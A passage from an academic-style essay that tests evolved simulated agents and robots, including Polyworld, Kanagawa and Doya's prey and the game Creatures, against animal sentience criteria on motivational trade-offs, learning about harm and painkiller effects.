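Neural networks can choose between actions without a special part for doing so. Petrosino, Parisi and Nolfi (2013), in *Selective attention enables action selection*, evolved robots to get as much energy as possible from the substances they ingested. The robots evolved to choose effectively between conflicting actions without such a part. They chose better when the network also had modulatory connections, through which some neurons can regulate the influence of others. This is relevant to the bee dispute because a signal that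 regulates another can produce an interaction, which a plain sum cannot do.

Parisi goes further in his outline of an "emotional" robot. Part of its network has states that help it decide faster and more accurately which need to pursue. He considers these emotions really "felt" because they have an identifiable function in the robot's behaviour. That function may be a reason to look for feeling, but it doesn't show that the states are felt, because it is disputed whether a state with that function must also feel like something.

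Similar caution applies to Scheutz, who reports that primitive forms of hunger, thirst, fear and anger are very likely to evolve in simulated agents in certain environments. These words name states by their role in controlling the agent. An agent in a state of "fear" may avoid others more, which we can verify without knowing whether the state involves any feeling.

The agents in *Basic emotions and adaptation* (Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues, 2017) come closer to meeting criterion 5. They evolved in surroundings that might be dangerous, and they first gathered information, then switched to the pattern of behaviour that would bring the most reward. They did this with or without recurrent connections, but performed and survived best with an internal unit that tracked time. This is more flexible than always fleeing or always approaching. However, selection had already shaped the pattern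 they switched to, so they could be following a more elaborate version of the wasp's rule.

### Evolving what counts as a reward

In the systems above, evolution shapes the network that controls behaviour. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), evolution instead shapes what agents find rewarding. The simulated prey and predators start with random networks and learn to move by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network to collect more reward. Offspring inherit their parent's reward function, with small mutations, but not what the parent learned.

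At each time step, a prey agent receives the reward

$$r=w_{\text{eat}}\,n+0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,m+0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}}+0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of food items the agent has just eaten and $m$ is its effort as a fraction of the maximum. The terms $s_{\text{prey}}$ and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 (out of range) to 1 (touching). The four weights evolve. Kanagawa and Doya use "fear" to mean a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$, a weight that makes being near a predator count against the agent.

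The weights determine how much exposure to a predator a piece of food can offset. For a prey agent with a food weight of 10 and a predator weight of −20, a predator at a sensor reading of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 point per step, while a piece of food adds 10. Leaving aside the risk of being eaten, the food offsets up to ten steps at that distance from the predator. If the predator weight is −40, it offsets only five.

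This reward is a common currency, although the researchers supplied it and evolution only adjusted how much each part counts. Even so, the trained network may not compare values when it acts. It may simply have acquired habits that earned reward in the past. Brown and Birch include habits learned from an unconscious reward signal among the mechanisms that can produce trade-offs without feeling.

Kanagawa and Doya ran the standard simulation five times, with almost 500 generations of prey in each run. In three runs, most prey evolved fear of predators. In the other two, most evolved a positive predator weight and a strong attraction to other prey. The researchers suggest that living in groups partly replaced individual avoidance. In one run, a lineage that lived in larger groups coexisted with a more solitary lineage that turned away from predators more sharply, until the solitary lineage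 became more numerous.

When predators had wider mouths and could catch prey more easily, the prey evolved stronger fear and a lower food weight. With more food in the environment, most prey evolved a positive predator weight. But frequent extinctions left only five of the 13 runs in this environment usable, and the populations that survived may not be typical.

In a world with stationary pits instead of predators, an agent that fell into a pit lost 10 units of energy, as much as ten pieces of food provide. All five surviving populations still evolved a positive reward for being near pits. Kanagawa and Doya suspect this happened because food collected around the pits. Many agents died there, but some survived three or four falls, and agents that kept away would have missed a lot of food.

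The individual agents can appear to accept harm for the sake of food without weighing the two. Their reward function makes being near a pit attractive whether or not there is food beside it, and it has no term for the energy lost in a fall. Pits were worth the risk on average, so selection favored agents that were attracted to them, much as it gave the wasps their rule for leaving a patch. One could test this by removing the food around the pits and seeing whether the agents still approached them.

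### What a proper test would need

An experiment on rats provides a good model. As Brown and Birch describe it, Balasko and Cabanac made thirsty rats go through a cold tunnel to reach a sweetened drink, and varied the tunnel's temperature and the drink's sweetness in small steps. The rats drank more when the tunnel was warmer and when the drink was sweeter. Both effects were gradual, so the researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a combination that was new to it.

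For evolved agents, an experimenter could use four levels of harm and four levels of reward, which gives 16 combinations. The population would evolve with eight of them, and the experimenter would then test individuals on the other eight without further selection. An agent that had inherited a separate response to each familiar combination would have no suitable response to the new ones. The agents would have to be able to sense the levels, which they could not do with the value of food in Acerbi and Parisi's simulation.

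The single neuron described above would still do well on this test, since it can add up new combinations as easily as old ones. The experimenter should therefore also check whether the effect of harm depends on the size of the reward, and whether it changes when the agent is hungry. If the agent can learn, the experimenter could use colours to stand for the different levels and change their meanings from one lifetime to the next, so that the agent has to choose from memory, as the bees did. Afterwards, the experimenter could look in the network for neurons whose activity tracks the overall value of an option, whatever mixture of harm and reward produces it.

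To weigh harm against hunger, a creature also needs separate inputs for the two, which Polyworld's agents lack. If a low health-energy reading makes an agent seek food more eagerly, an injury that lowers the reading will do the same, even when it would be safer to stay away.

Kanagawa and Doya's simulation comes closest to what this test requires. Predators can be at any distance, the network receives the agent's energy level separately, and individuals learn during their lives. But all the food provides the same amount of energy, and the researchers measured how sharply prey turned away from predators but did not vary what the prey would lose by turning. Foods with different colours and energy values would make the full test possible.

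### Verdicts on criterion 5

| System | What it weighs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Polyworld | Unknown; its energy input mixes injury with hunger | Untested |
| Framsticks | Unknown | Untested |
| Khepera homing robot | Its need for energy against time spent driving around | Fails, because no harm is involved |
| Large grid world | Several bodily needs; nobody has varied danger against reward | Untested |
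| Organisms with a pain unit | A fixed damage signal against the position of food | Fails, except in the formal sense that one neuron adds the two |
| Organisms needing food and water | One need against another | Fails, because no harm is involved |
| Pacella and colleagues' agents | Possible danger against reward | Partly met at most, since selection shaped the responses in advance |
| Kanagawa and Doya's prey | The nearness of predators against food | Partly met: they learn from a shared scale, but nobody has tested individual choices |

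## Can they learn what harms them?

Criterion 7 is associative learning about noxious stimuli. Many evolved agents avoid danger, but most do so because of their genes. To credit an agent with learning, we need evidence that that individual changed its behavior because of something that happened to it.

### Kinds of learning

| Kind of learning | What a crab might do | Counts towards criterion 7? |
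|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Reacts less and less to a shadow that keeps passing | No |
| Sensitisation | Reacts more strongly to everything after a shock | No |
| Classical conditioning | Flinches at a light that has come on together with shocks | Yes |
| Instrumental learning | Stops entering a shelter because entering it led to shocks | Yes, and more strongly |
| Trace conditioning | Flinches at a light that went off some time before each shock | Yes, and more strongly |
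| Reversal learning | Changes shelters after the shocks move from one to the other | Yes, and more strongly |

A crab that has just had a shock may flinch at a light it would otherwise ignore. This is called sensitisation, and it is easy to mistake for classical conditioning. Experimenters therefore give a control group the same number of lights and shocks, but at unrelated times. If only the crabs that got the light and shock together flinch at the light, they have learned to connect the two.

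Magee and Elwood tested instrumental learning in *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning in the shore crab* (2013). They put shore crabs, which prefer the dark, in a brightly lit chamber with two dark shelters, one of which always gave the crab shocks. Crabs that got a shock in the second trial were more likely to choose the other shelter in the third. Over the ten trials, a growing share of the crabs that entered the shock shelter came back out into the light. In a final test, swapping the visual patterns above the shelters made no difference, but crabs that started facing a different way went to the shock shelter. The crabs had learned which way to move rather than what the safe shelter looked like. Sensitisation cannot explain this, since it would not favour one direction.

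Experiments on humans give us a reason to take trace conditioning more seriously than the simplest kind of conditioning. In *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems* (1998), Clark and Squire played volunteers a sound before a puff of air to the eye. People learned to blink at the sound whether or not they had noticed the connection if the sound overlapped with the puff, but in trace conditioning, where a gap separated the two, only those who had noticed the connection learned. Other researchers have questioned how strict this difference is, and experiments that hide a stimulus from conscious perception test the link with consciousness more directly.

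Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka set a higher standard, unlimited associative learning, in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features. If blue circles and red squares give shocks but red circles and blue squares are safe, for example, the animal has to learn about the combinations, because neither colour nor shape alone predicts the shock. It can also learn new sequences of actions, link events separated in time, build new associations on earlier ones, and quickly revise what it has learned when something good turns bad. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that the capacities this learning requires are together enough for a minimal form of consciousness, but they do not treat a lack of unlimited associative learning as proof that an animal feels nothing.

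### Polyworld's learning rule

Every agent in the original Polyworld can change its connections throughout its life. After each update of the neurons, the program applies this Hebbian rule:

$$s_{ij}^{t+1}=s_{ij}^{t}+\eta\,(a_i^{t+1}-0.5)(a_j^{t}-0.5)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $a_j$ is the activity of the sender, $a_i$ is the activity of the receiver, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the changes look like this:

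| Receiver's activity | Sender's activity | Change in the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.012 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +0.020 |

A connection's value rises when both neurons' activations are above the midpoint of 0.5 or both are below it, and falls when they are on opposite sides. An excitatory connection can weaken to zero but cannot become inhibitory. The genes set separate learning rates for different groups of neurons, typically between 0 and 0.2. Yaeger explains that this lets evolution make some connections instinctive and leave others open to learning. In the version Williams describes, connections stronger than half the maximum also slowly decay.

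This rule could produce a simple kind of classical conditioning, even though it doesn't depend on whether the agent has just been harmed or helped. Suppose an agent speeds up whenever it sees a red attacker, and something blue is usually nearby. If the blue input is at 0.8 and the movement neuron at 0.9, the connection between them grows by 0.012 per step, or 0.6 over 50 steps. Blue alone will then make the agent move faster than it did before.

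But the same connection also strengthens when nothing happens. While the agent rests with no blue in sight, the blue input is at 0 and the movement neuron may be at 0.1, which adds 0.02 to the connection per step. Thirty such steps strengthen it as much as 50 steps of attacks accompanied by blue. An agent could therefore start to speed up at the sight of blue even if it had never seen blue during an attack.

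Repeated attacks can also cause sensitisation. If red already makes the agent move, each attack strengthens the connection from the red input to the movement neuron, so the agent reacts more strongly to red next time. This might be useful, but it doesn't count towards criterion 7.

Learning from consequences is even harder under Polyworld's learning rule. When an agent approaches a red neighbour and gets hurt, its red input and movement neuron are active at the same time, so the rule strengthens the connection that produced the mistake. The loss of health-energy changes one input to the network, but the rule does not use that loss to correct the other connections. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that for learning to improve behaviour, an animal needs an innate way of evaluating how its actions affect its fitness. Polyworld's rule includes no such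 evaluation, though an evolved circuit could conceivably supply one by changing the movement neuron's activity after an injury.

### The conditioning trials that never happened

In 1994 Yaeger hoped that someone would move a capable Polyworld agent into a maze and use it in classical conditioning experiments. He was optimistic because A. Harry Klopf had reproduced more than 15 conditioning phenomena in a single artificial neuron. But Klopf used a differential Hebbian rule, which responds to changes in activity rather than its level. Under this rule, a cue that stays absent while nothing happens has no effect on the connection, so Klopf's success is weak evidence of what Polyworld's rule can do.

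No published conditioning trial with a Polyworld agent appears to exist. Williams's review of earlier work with the program does not mention one.

The trial would be fairly easy to run, because an experimenter can copy an agent exactly. One copy would see a blue patch just before each of several weak attacks. A second copy would get the same patches and attacks at unrelated times, and a third would get the same treatment as the first, but with its learning rates set to zero. If only the first copy later flees from blue, it has learned the association by changing its connections. If the third copy flees too, the network must have stored the association another way, perhaps as activity circulating in its loops.

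The experimenter could then leave a gap between the patch and the attack to test trace conditioning. Polyworld's rule compares the receiver's activity with the sender's activity one step earlier, so it cannot directly link events that are further apart. The agent would need an internal neuron that stays active after the patch has gone.

### Avoiding poison without learning about it

Williams's simulations show why avoiding something harmful is not enough evidence of learning. In one of his later worlds, some of the food is red and takes energy away from an agent that eats it. The poison gets stronger over the first 10,000 time steps, until a single piece can kill an agent in full health. The agents evolved to steer around the red pieces or to stop eating when they saw them. In earlier simulations, Williams had given the first generation a tendency to avoid red, but he did not do so here,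 so this behaviour evolved in the poisoned world.

However, he had limited Hebbian learning to the period before birth, when the network receives only random visual noise. He did this partly because connections that change during life make a network hard to analyse. So no agent could learn from tasting the poison, and those that avoided it used wiring they had from birth.

Learning had little advantage over inherited behaviour in this world. Red was poisonous for every generation, so an inherited response worked from the start, while an agent that had to taste the poison to learn about it might die. Learning is useful when the signs of danger differ between generations but stay the same for most of a lifetime. To look for learned avoidance, an experimenter could switch learning back on, make the poison milder and change its colour every few thousand time steps.

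Memory for recent events seems to matter little in Polyworld generally. Williams measured how much a neuron's past activity helps predict its next state, and found that it helps very little. He concluded that the agents mostly react to what is in front of them. Past activity helped more in the world with poison than in two easier worlds, but still only a little. Williams held learned connections constant during these measurements, so they cover only memory carried by neural activity.

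### A robot that keeps count of its mistakes

Pacella and colleagues evolved agents to explore surroundings that might be dangerous. They modelled the task on threat conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone precedes a shock. The agent, a simulated humanoid robot, looks at a board with 16 coloured circles and can press one button to store a circle or another to discard it. It should store every circle in a safe trial and discard every circle in a dangerous one. The circles look the same in both kinds of trial, so the robot has to try something to find out which kind it is in.

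The network has 49 visual inputs and three more that the program calculates. A "safe sensation" input rises with each correct action, a "fear sensation" input rises with each mistake, and a clock rises with time. The fear input is

$$F(n)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10n/16+3}}$$

where $n$ is the number of mistakes so far. It starts at about 0.05 and reaches 0.38 after four mistakes. Correct actions earn more as the trial goes on: one at step 700 is worth about 20 times as much as one at step 100, which leaves time to explore cheaply.

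For each of five kinds of network, Pacella and colleagues evolved ten populations for 5,000 generations. The table shows how many of the 16 circles the best individual of each kind handled correctly and incorrectly in an average trial. A feedforward network has no loops.

| Network | Safe trials: right / wrong | Dangerous trials: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, with clock | 10.0 / 2.5 | 10.3 / 3.0 |
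| Recurrent, without clock | 9.6 / 2.6 | 8.3 / 3.1 |
| Feedforward, with clock | 8.0 / 3.7 | 11.4 / 0.7 |
| Feedforward, with clock, evolved with two shades of circle | 11.4 / 1.4 | 8.6 / 3.8 |
| Feedforward, without clock | 2.2 / 3.1 | 3.6 / 1.5 |

Four of the five networks clearly adjusted to the kind of trial they were in, but their connections came from the genes and never changed. The feedforward networks also have no memory. The record of past mistakes is in the two sensation inputs, which the program updates for the robot.

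The feedforward network with a clock probably begins by discarding circles, and starts storing them if the fear input rises. Pacella and colleagues think the robots begin by storing circles, as if they assumed that the world was safe. But this network averaged only 0.7 mistaken stores in dangerous trials, so in at least a quarter of those trials it never stored anything. Even in safe trials, it discarded about two more circles than it stored between steps 500 and 550. If it does discard first, "fear" makes this robot store the circles, and the input is better understood as a count of errors.

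The harm is also slight. Pacella and colleagues describe an electric shock that shortens the robot's life after a wrong action, but under their detailed rules, the robot loses only one time step out of 1,000 for handling a circle, whether its action is right or wrong. The robots change their behavior because of its consequences, which resembles instrumental learning. They do not learn that any particular sight predicts a shock, because nothing distinguishes a dangerous circle from a safe one.

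### Learning with fixed connections

Other researchers have evolved networks that do learn associations without changing their connections. *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits* (Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer, 2007) describes small recurrent circuits that had to learn which smells meant edible food. A smell that meant edible food in one environment meant inedible food in another, so a fixed response to each smell would not work. The circuits settled into a different pattern of activity for each environment, and that pattern produced the right responses. A bad experience with a food could switch the circuit from one pattern to the other.

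Izquierdo and Harvey (2007), in *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in an Evolved Situated Agent*, evolved simulated agents to search for food and associate it with one of two temperatures. The agents also had to relearn the association during their lives, a form of reversal learning. With Beer, they extended the task in *Associative Learning on a Continuum in Evolved Dynamical Neural Networks* (2008). When the temperature came from a small set, the best circuits again worked by moving between a few internal states, but when it could be anywhere within a range, the circuits stored the learned temperature as a continuous quantity.

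None of this is learning about harm, because inedible food does not injure the agent and the temperatures only indicate where food is. This behaviour does raise the question of whether criterion 7 requires connection strengths to change. *Learning and evolution* reserves the word "learning" for such changes and reports that many researchers call activity in recurrent neurons "memory", but it notes that the two can produce similar behaviour.

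Birch and colleagues define the criterion by behaviour. Magee and Elwood did not examine their crabs' synapses, and their result would count just as much if the crabs had stored the location of the shocks as lasting neural activity. Since nobody requires evidence of synaptic change in crabs, it would be inconsistent to reject an evolved agent for lacking it.

Some of these circuits can learn very little, which is a stronger objection to them than their fixed connections. A circuit with two internal states can learn which of two situations it is in, but evolution has already set its response to both. A network with changing connections could be just as limited, if it used them only to choose between the same two responses. It matters more how many associations the agent can learn, and whether they include ones its ancestors never encountered. By this standard, the circuit that can learn any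 temperature within a range is better evidence than the one that switches between two states, although both have fixed connections. Neither comes close to unlimited associative learning.

### Letting rewards control learning

Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues (2008) gave evolution a way to supply what Polyworld's rule lacks. In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios*, they evolved networks with ordinary neurons and modulatory neurons. A modulatory neuron does not excite or inhibit its target but controls how fast the target's incoming connections change:

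$$\Delta w=\tanh(m/2)\;\eta\,(A\,y_i y_j+B\,y_j+C\,y_i+D)$$

Here $y_j$ and $y_i$ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, $m$ is the total modulatory signal the receiving neuron gets, and evolution sets the other values. If $m$ is zero, the connection stays the same however active the two neurons are. If $m$ is negative, the change reverses, so activity that would strengthen the connection when $m$ is positive weakens it instead.

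The agents had to find the larger of two rewards in a T-shaped maze. The larger reward sometimes moved to the other arm, and the agent then had to abandon the choice it had learned. Networks that could evolve modulatory neurons learned better than those that could not. An agent in this task changes its connections in response to the consequences of its choices, and moving the reward also tests for reversal learning.

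But the agents learned where to find a reward, not what would hurt them. To test criterion 7, an experimenter could replace the smaller reward with an injury that the agent survives, and move the injury from one arm to the other. The experimenter could also test the agents in mazes unlike those they evolved in, to see whether they can learn more than a choice between left and right.

### Animats with a pain sensor and changing connections

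The animats in Hahm's *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* (2025) have most of the parts they would need to learn about harm. Each has separate inputs for energy and health, and a pain sensor that measures how much damage attackers did to it in the current time step. Hunger and effort do not affect this sensor. It is therefore closer to a nociceptor than Acerbi and Parisi's pain unit, which can only be on or off. However, it does not show where on the body the damage is.

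An animat also has time to learn from an attack. It starts with 100 units of health, and each attacker can remove at most one unit per time step, so a lone attacker needs at least four seconds to kill it. An animat lives for up to about 90 seconds.

In some of the experiments, the connections change during life according to a rule with four evolved coefficients:

$$\Delta w=r\,(A\,y_i y_j+B\,y_i+C\,y_j+D)$$

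Here $y_i$ is the sender's activity, $y_j$ is the receiver's, and $r$ is the learning rate. Polyworld's rule is the special case where $A$ is 1, $B$ and $C$ are −0.5, and $D$ is 0.25. If evolution instead makes $A$ positive and the other three zero, a connection grows only when both neurons are active, and no longer grows when both are inactive. But the general rule has no modulatory signal, so pain can influence learning only by changing the activity of other neurons.

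Hahm compared networks with and without this rule, using wheeled robots on a flat plain. The program added new animats whenever the population fell too low, so he measured the share that were born to other animats instead. In networks of simple neurons like Polyworld's, learning raised this share by 5 to 10 percentage points throughout the experiment, with a peak of 57 per cent. In networks whose neurons change state gradually, it made little or no difference. Each result is an average of only three runs.

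The improvement suggests that changing connections can be useful, but not that the animats learned about harm. They may have adjusted how they moved or approached food. Two features of their world also make it a poor place to learn whom to avoid. An animat can see that another is near but not whether it is attacking, so it could at most learn to avoid all other animats, including possible mates. Animats also have little reason to attack each other, because a dead one leaves no food.

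Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey give the clearest case of learned avoidance so far. They start life with a random network, so any that skilfully keep away from predators must have learned to do so. They learn from an inherited penalty for being near a predator, since being caught kills them. They also learn nothing directly from falling into a pit, because their reward function ignores the lost energy.

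### Verdicts on criterion 7

| System | Do connections change during life? | What it learns about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Polyworld | Yes | Unknown | Untested |
| Williams's agents in the poisoned world | No | Nothing; they avoid poison from birth | Fails |
| Framsticks | Not with the neuron types its developers describe | Unknown | Untested; loops might store associations, and a user could add a neuron that learns |
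| Khepera homing robot | No | Nothing shown | Fails, with no harm to learn about |
| Large grid world | No, and the network has no memory | Nothing | Fails |
| Organisms with a pain unit | No, and the network has no memory | Nothing | Fails |
| Di Paolo's robots | Yes | How to steer after a sensor swap | Fails, because no harm is involved |
| Six-legged robot | No; a separate program updates its predictions | Which gaits are slow after damage | Fails, because it learns about speed and not harm |
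| Pacella and colleagues' robots | No | Whether to store or discard | Partly met at most; the program counts the mistakes |
| Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer's circuits | No | Which smells mean edible food | Learns associations, but not about harm |
| Izquierdo and Harvey's agents | No | Which temperature means food | Learns associations, but not about harm |
| Soltoggio and colleagues' agents | Yes | Where the larger reward is | Passes reversal learning for reward; untested for harm |
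| Hahm's animats | Yes, in some experiments | Unknown | Untested |
| Kanagawa and Doya's prey | Yes | How to behave near predators | Met if being near a predator counts as a noxious stimulus |

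## Which criteria lose their meaning in software?

Criteria 4 and 8 concern how painkillers and anaesthetics affect an injured animal. Most evolved agents have no chemistry for a drug to act on, so these two criteria are the hardest to apply. The other six also rest on assumptions about bodies and injuries that may not hold for a program.

### An octopus and a local anaesthetic

In 2021, the biologist Robyn Crook tested whether octopuses value relief from an injury. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* reviews her experiment, which went as follows:

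1. An octopus explored a tank with two chambers, one marked with dots and one with stripes, and Crook noted which it preferred.
2. She injected acetic acid into one of its arms and confined it to the chamber it had preferred.
3. She then injected the same spot with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and confined the octopus to the other chamber for 20 minutes.
4. Later, the octopus could choose freely between the chambers.

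Other octopuses got salt water in place of the acid, the lidocaine or both. Each of the four groups had seven or eight animals.

Octopuses given only acid avoided the chamber where they had been after the injection. Those given acid and then lidocaine came to prefer the lidocaine chamber. Octopuses given only lidocaine did not, so the drug does not seem attractive in itself. Lidocaine also stopped the octopuses from grooming the injected arm, which is evidence for criterion 4.

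The experiment had no comparison group of octopuses that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, and then 20 minutes in the second chamber. These octopuses might also have preferred the second chamber, perhaps because the acid's effect was already fading. The reviewers therefore have only medium confidence that octopuses meet criterion 8.

Crook also recorded from the nerves between the arms and the brain, but Sinmez and colleagues point out that she had removed the brain for these recordings. The nerves stayed active for more than 30 minutes after the acid injection, and lidocaine quickly silenced them. This is good evidence that lidocaine blocks the signal, but it does not show what an octopus's brain does with it.

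### Why drugs count as evidence

Birch and colleagues explain that painkillers normally work by taking the place of the body's own neurotransmitters, so drug tests can reveal mechanisms that humans and other animals share. In bobtail squid, drugs from three classes reduced responses to noxious stimuli at doses similar to those that work in fish. In zebrafish, morphine prevented writhing after an acid injection, and naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, cancelled this effect.

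Such tests can also fail. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) report that crabs rubbed a leg injected with acid and held it off the floor, and that morphine did not reduce these responses. Morphine did change the crabs' behaviour in other ways, so it was active. Researchers cannot assume that a human painkiller will work even in animals, which is part of why a positive result is informative.

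### Turning down a damage signal

The closest software equivalent of lidocaine is to reduce an agent's damage input. We can calculate what this would do to Acerbi and Parisi's organisms, which stop moving while their pain unit is on. Let us again assume a standard logistic output, a pain weight of −8 and a total input of 2 from the food pathway. The experimenter lets through only part of the pain signal:

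| Pain signal let through | Total input to the movement neuron | Output for forward movement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6 | 0.002 |
| 50% | −2 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 2 | 0.88 |

These numbers can be calculated from the network's weights without running the program, although they look like the results of a painkiller trial in which higher doses restore more movement. The network has no memory, so an organism whose pain unit reads zero must behave exactly like a healthy one. Adding random noise, as Acerbi and Parisi's noise gene does, makes both the signal and the organism's response less reliable. Lowering the pain input or adding noise to it can show only that the network was using that input.

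Local anaesthetics have a similar weakness in animals. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, researchers injected acid and lidocaine into the same point on an arm, with six animals in each group. Lidocaine reduced the grooming, probably by blocking the signal at its source. But the result is at least evidence of shared chemistry, and changing a number in a program cannot provide such evidence.

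A better substitute would act inside the network. Mice with an injured nerve normally come to prefer a place where they have received the painkiller gabapentin. In an experiment by Sinmez and colleagues, injured mice with fewer opioid receptors of one type in a region of the cortex did not develop this preference, but they were still abnormally sensitive to touch. Reducing these receptors therefore affected how much the mice valued relief without removing their immediate reaction to touch.

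An experimenter could look for the same separation in an evolved agent by removing internal neurons one at a time. If removing a neuron stopped the agent from seeking relief but not from reacting to damage, that neuron would have a more specific role than carrying the damage signal. Acerbi and Parisi's organisms could not pass this test because their pain unit connects directly to the outputs.

An animal can also meet criterion 4 through its own neurotransmitters, and networks can have internal signals with a comparable role. To look for one, an experimenter could let agents evolve in a world where resting after an injury is usually best but is fatal when a predator is near. A network might then evolve a signal that suppresses its response to damage during an escape. This would be more informative than turning the input down by hand, since the experimenter would not have decided in advance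 that the signal should exist. Such a signal would still be weak evidence of feeling. Sinmez and colleagues note that artificial networks already use diffuse signals, which affect many neurons at once, to improve learning.

### An agent that can silence its own damage signal

Criterion 8 is easier to translate into software than criterion 4. It requires something that relieves the effects of an injury, which could be an action instead of a chemical. For example, Acerbi and Parisi's organisms could have an extra output that switches off the pain unit until the damage clears. How this output would evolve depends on a detail of the fitness function.

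According to the paper, an organism loses two points if it moves while its pain unit is 1. If the program follows this wording exactly, an organism that switched the unit off could keep looking for food without the penalty, so selection would favour organisms that switched it off whenever it came on.

If the penalty depended on the damage itself, an organism that silenced the signal and kept moving would lose 40 points over 20 damaged steps. It would probably find no more than about two pieces of food in that time, because even the best organisms scored below 50 over 500 steps. Selection would therefore work against this behavior.

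Under the first rule, the organisms would appear to take a painkiller when injured, but they would do so from birth because this behavior had earned their ancestors points. An octopus's ancestors never had access to lidocaine, so selection cannot have given it a specific habit of seeking the drug. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should use agents that can learn and introduce the silencing action only after evolution has finished.

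Even a learned preference could be reward-seeking. An agent might learn from a reward of +1 for each piece of food and −1 for each step with the damage signal on. Silencing the signal for one step would then improve its total reward as much as eating one piece of food. The learning rule reinforces both actions for the same reason, and nothing in it distinguishes relief from reward.

The minus sign doesn't settle the question either, because it depends on where the programmer sets zero. If the programmer adds 1 to the reward at every step, a damaged step without food scores 0 instead of −1, and a healthy one scores +1 instead of 0. In a life of fixed length, the same behaviour still earns the most reward, but silencing the signal now looks like a way to earn a reward instead of a way to escape a penalty.

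Some controls would still help. An undamaged agent should have the same action available, to test whether agents use it regardless of injury. A damaged agent should also have an action that takes the same effort but leaves the signal on, a comparison missing from Crook's experiment. The experimenter should keep the signal off until the agent has left the place where it got relief. In one study, calves whose horn buds had been removed avoided a pen where they had received the painkiller ketoprofen, possibly because the drug wore off while they were still there.

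No published experiment appears to have given an evolved agent such an action. The evidence on crabs has the same gap. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* compares decapods with a list of 17 pain criteria and finds that they meet 14. Nobody had reported testing them for the other three, which are self-administering a painkiller, giving something up to get one, and learning from relief.

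The closest work in software concerns pleasure. Some animals return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine or morphine, although the drugs have no nutritional value. Many scientists take this behaviour, called hedonic place preference, as a sign of feeling. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), Solms, Grimbly and colleagues argue that a simple artificial agent can display it too. They designed the agent to be uncertain about its needs and how the resources around it relate to those needs, and describe this uncertainty as felt.

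Sinmez and colleagues say that a proposal by Solms and colleagues for the same kind of test reports no completed demonstration, though they may mean a different paper. In any case, an attraction to something without nutritional value would meet criterion 8 only if it depended on injury. Showing that an agent represents uncertainty about its needs also would not show that it feels that uncertainty.

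### Creatures and its simulated painkillers

The computer game *Creatures* is the best counterexample to the claim that software has no chemistry. Its virtual pets have a simulated biochemistry as well as a neural network (Grand, Cliff and Malhotra, 1996). Players raise and breed the pets, and offspring inherit their parents' genes with some mutations. However, the designers configured the original genome of about 320 genes, so much of what the creatures can do comes from design.

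Each chemical in Creatures is a number from 0 to 255, with a second number for its concentration. It has no properties of its own, so genes determine how it reacts with other chemicals, what causes the body to release it, and where receptors respond to it. A receptor can change values in many parts of the brain, so a chemical can affect how neurons work or how strongly they learn.

Creatures does have a pain variable. One of its chemicals represents "the drive to avoid pain", and its concentration measures how urgent that drive is. Drives go up and down through two kinds of reaction:

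$$\text{drive raiser}\rightarrow\text{drive}+\text{punishment}$$

$$\text{drive reducer}+\text{drive}\rightarrow\text{reward}$$

The punishment and reward chemicals then change the connections behind the creature's recent actions, so it becomes less likely to repeat punished actions and more likely to repeat rewarded ones. Grand and colleagues do not name a painkiller, but a chemical that reduces the pain drive would fit their general scheme.

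Such a reducer would reproduce an important part of Crook's result. Suppose the reaction turns one unit of the reducer and one unit of the pain drive into one unit of reward. Then 40 units of the reducer can yield 40 units of reward in a creature whose pain drive is at 100, but only 10 if the drive is at 10, and none if it is at 0. The creatures learn to eat when they are hungry but not when they are full in the same way, so they should also be able to learn to use a source of the reducer when they are hurt and to leave it alone otherwise.

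If so, Creatures could meet criterion 8 and the part of criterion 4 that concerns drugs. But that result would follow from the two reactions the designers chose. Researchers had to test whether morphine reduced crabs' responses to acid, and found that it did not. In Creatures, a pain reducer lowers the pain drive by definition. The designers could also swap the labels "pain" and "hunger" throughout the program without changing what the creatures do.

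Genes for receptors and reactions can mutate and duplicate, and Grand and colleagues deliberately left room for new chemical effects on the brain. A lineage could therefore evolve a chemical that suppressed the pain drive during an emergency. That would be a discovery about the creatures and not just about the designers' choices, but Grand and colleagues report no such case in their paper.

### What is a region in a small network?

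Criterion 2 requires brain regions that combine information from different senses. Anatomists can usually identify a region in an animal by its position, cell types and connections, and then investigate what it does. A simulated network may have only a few neurons, none of which has a position. If we call a group of neurons a region because it combines inputs, we assume the property we are supposed to test for.

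Creatures groups its neurons into named "lobes", but a lobe is only a set of neurons that the program builds with the same settings. The name "perception lobe" is therefore no evidence of perception, which has to be judged by how the neurons are connected. The perception lobe receives about 128 inputs, and each of the 640 neurons in the "concept lobe" responds to a combination of one to four of them. The 640 neurons can't cover all of the roughly 11 million possible combinations at once, so they search for useful ones during the creature's life and keep those that rewards or punishments reinforce.

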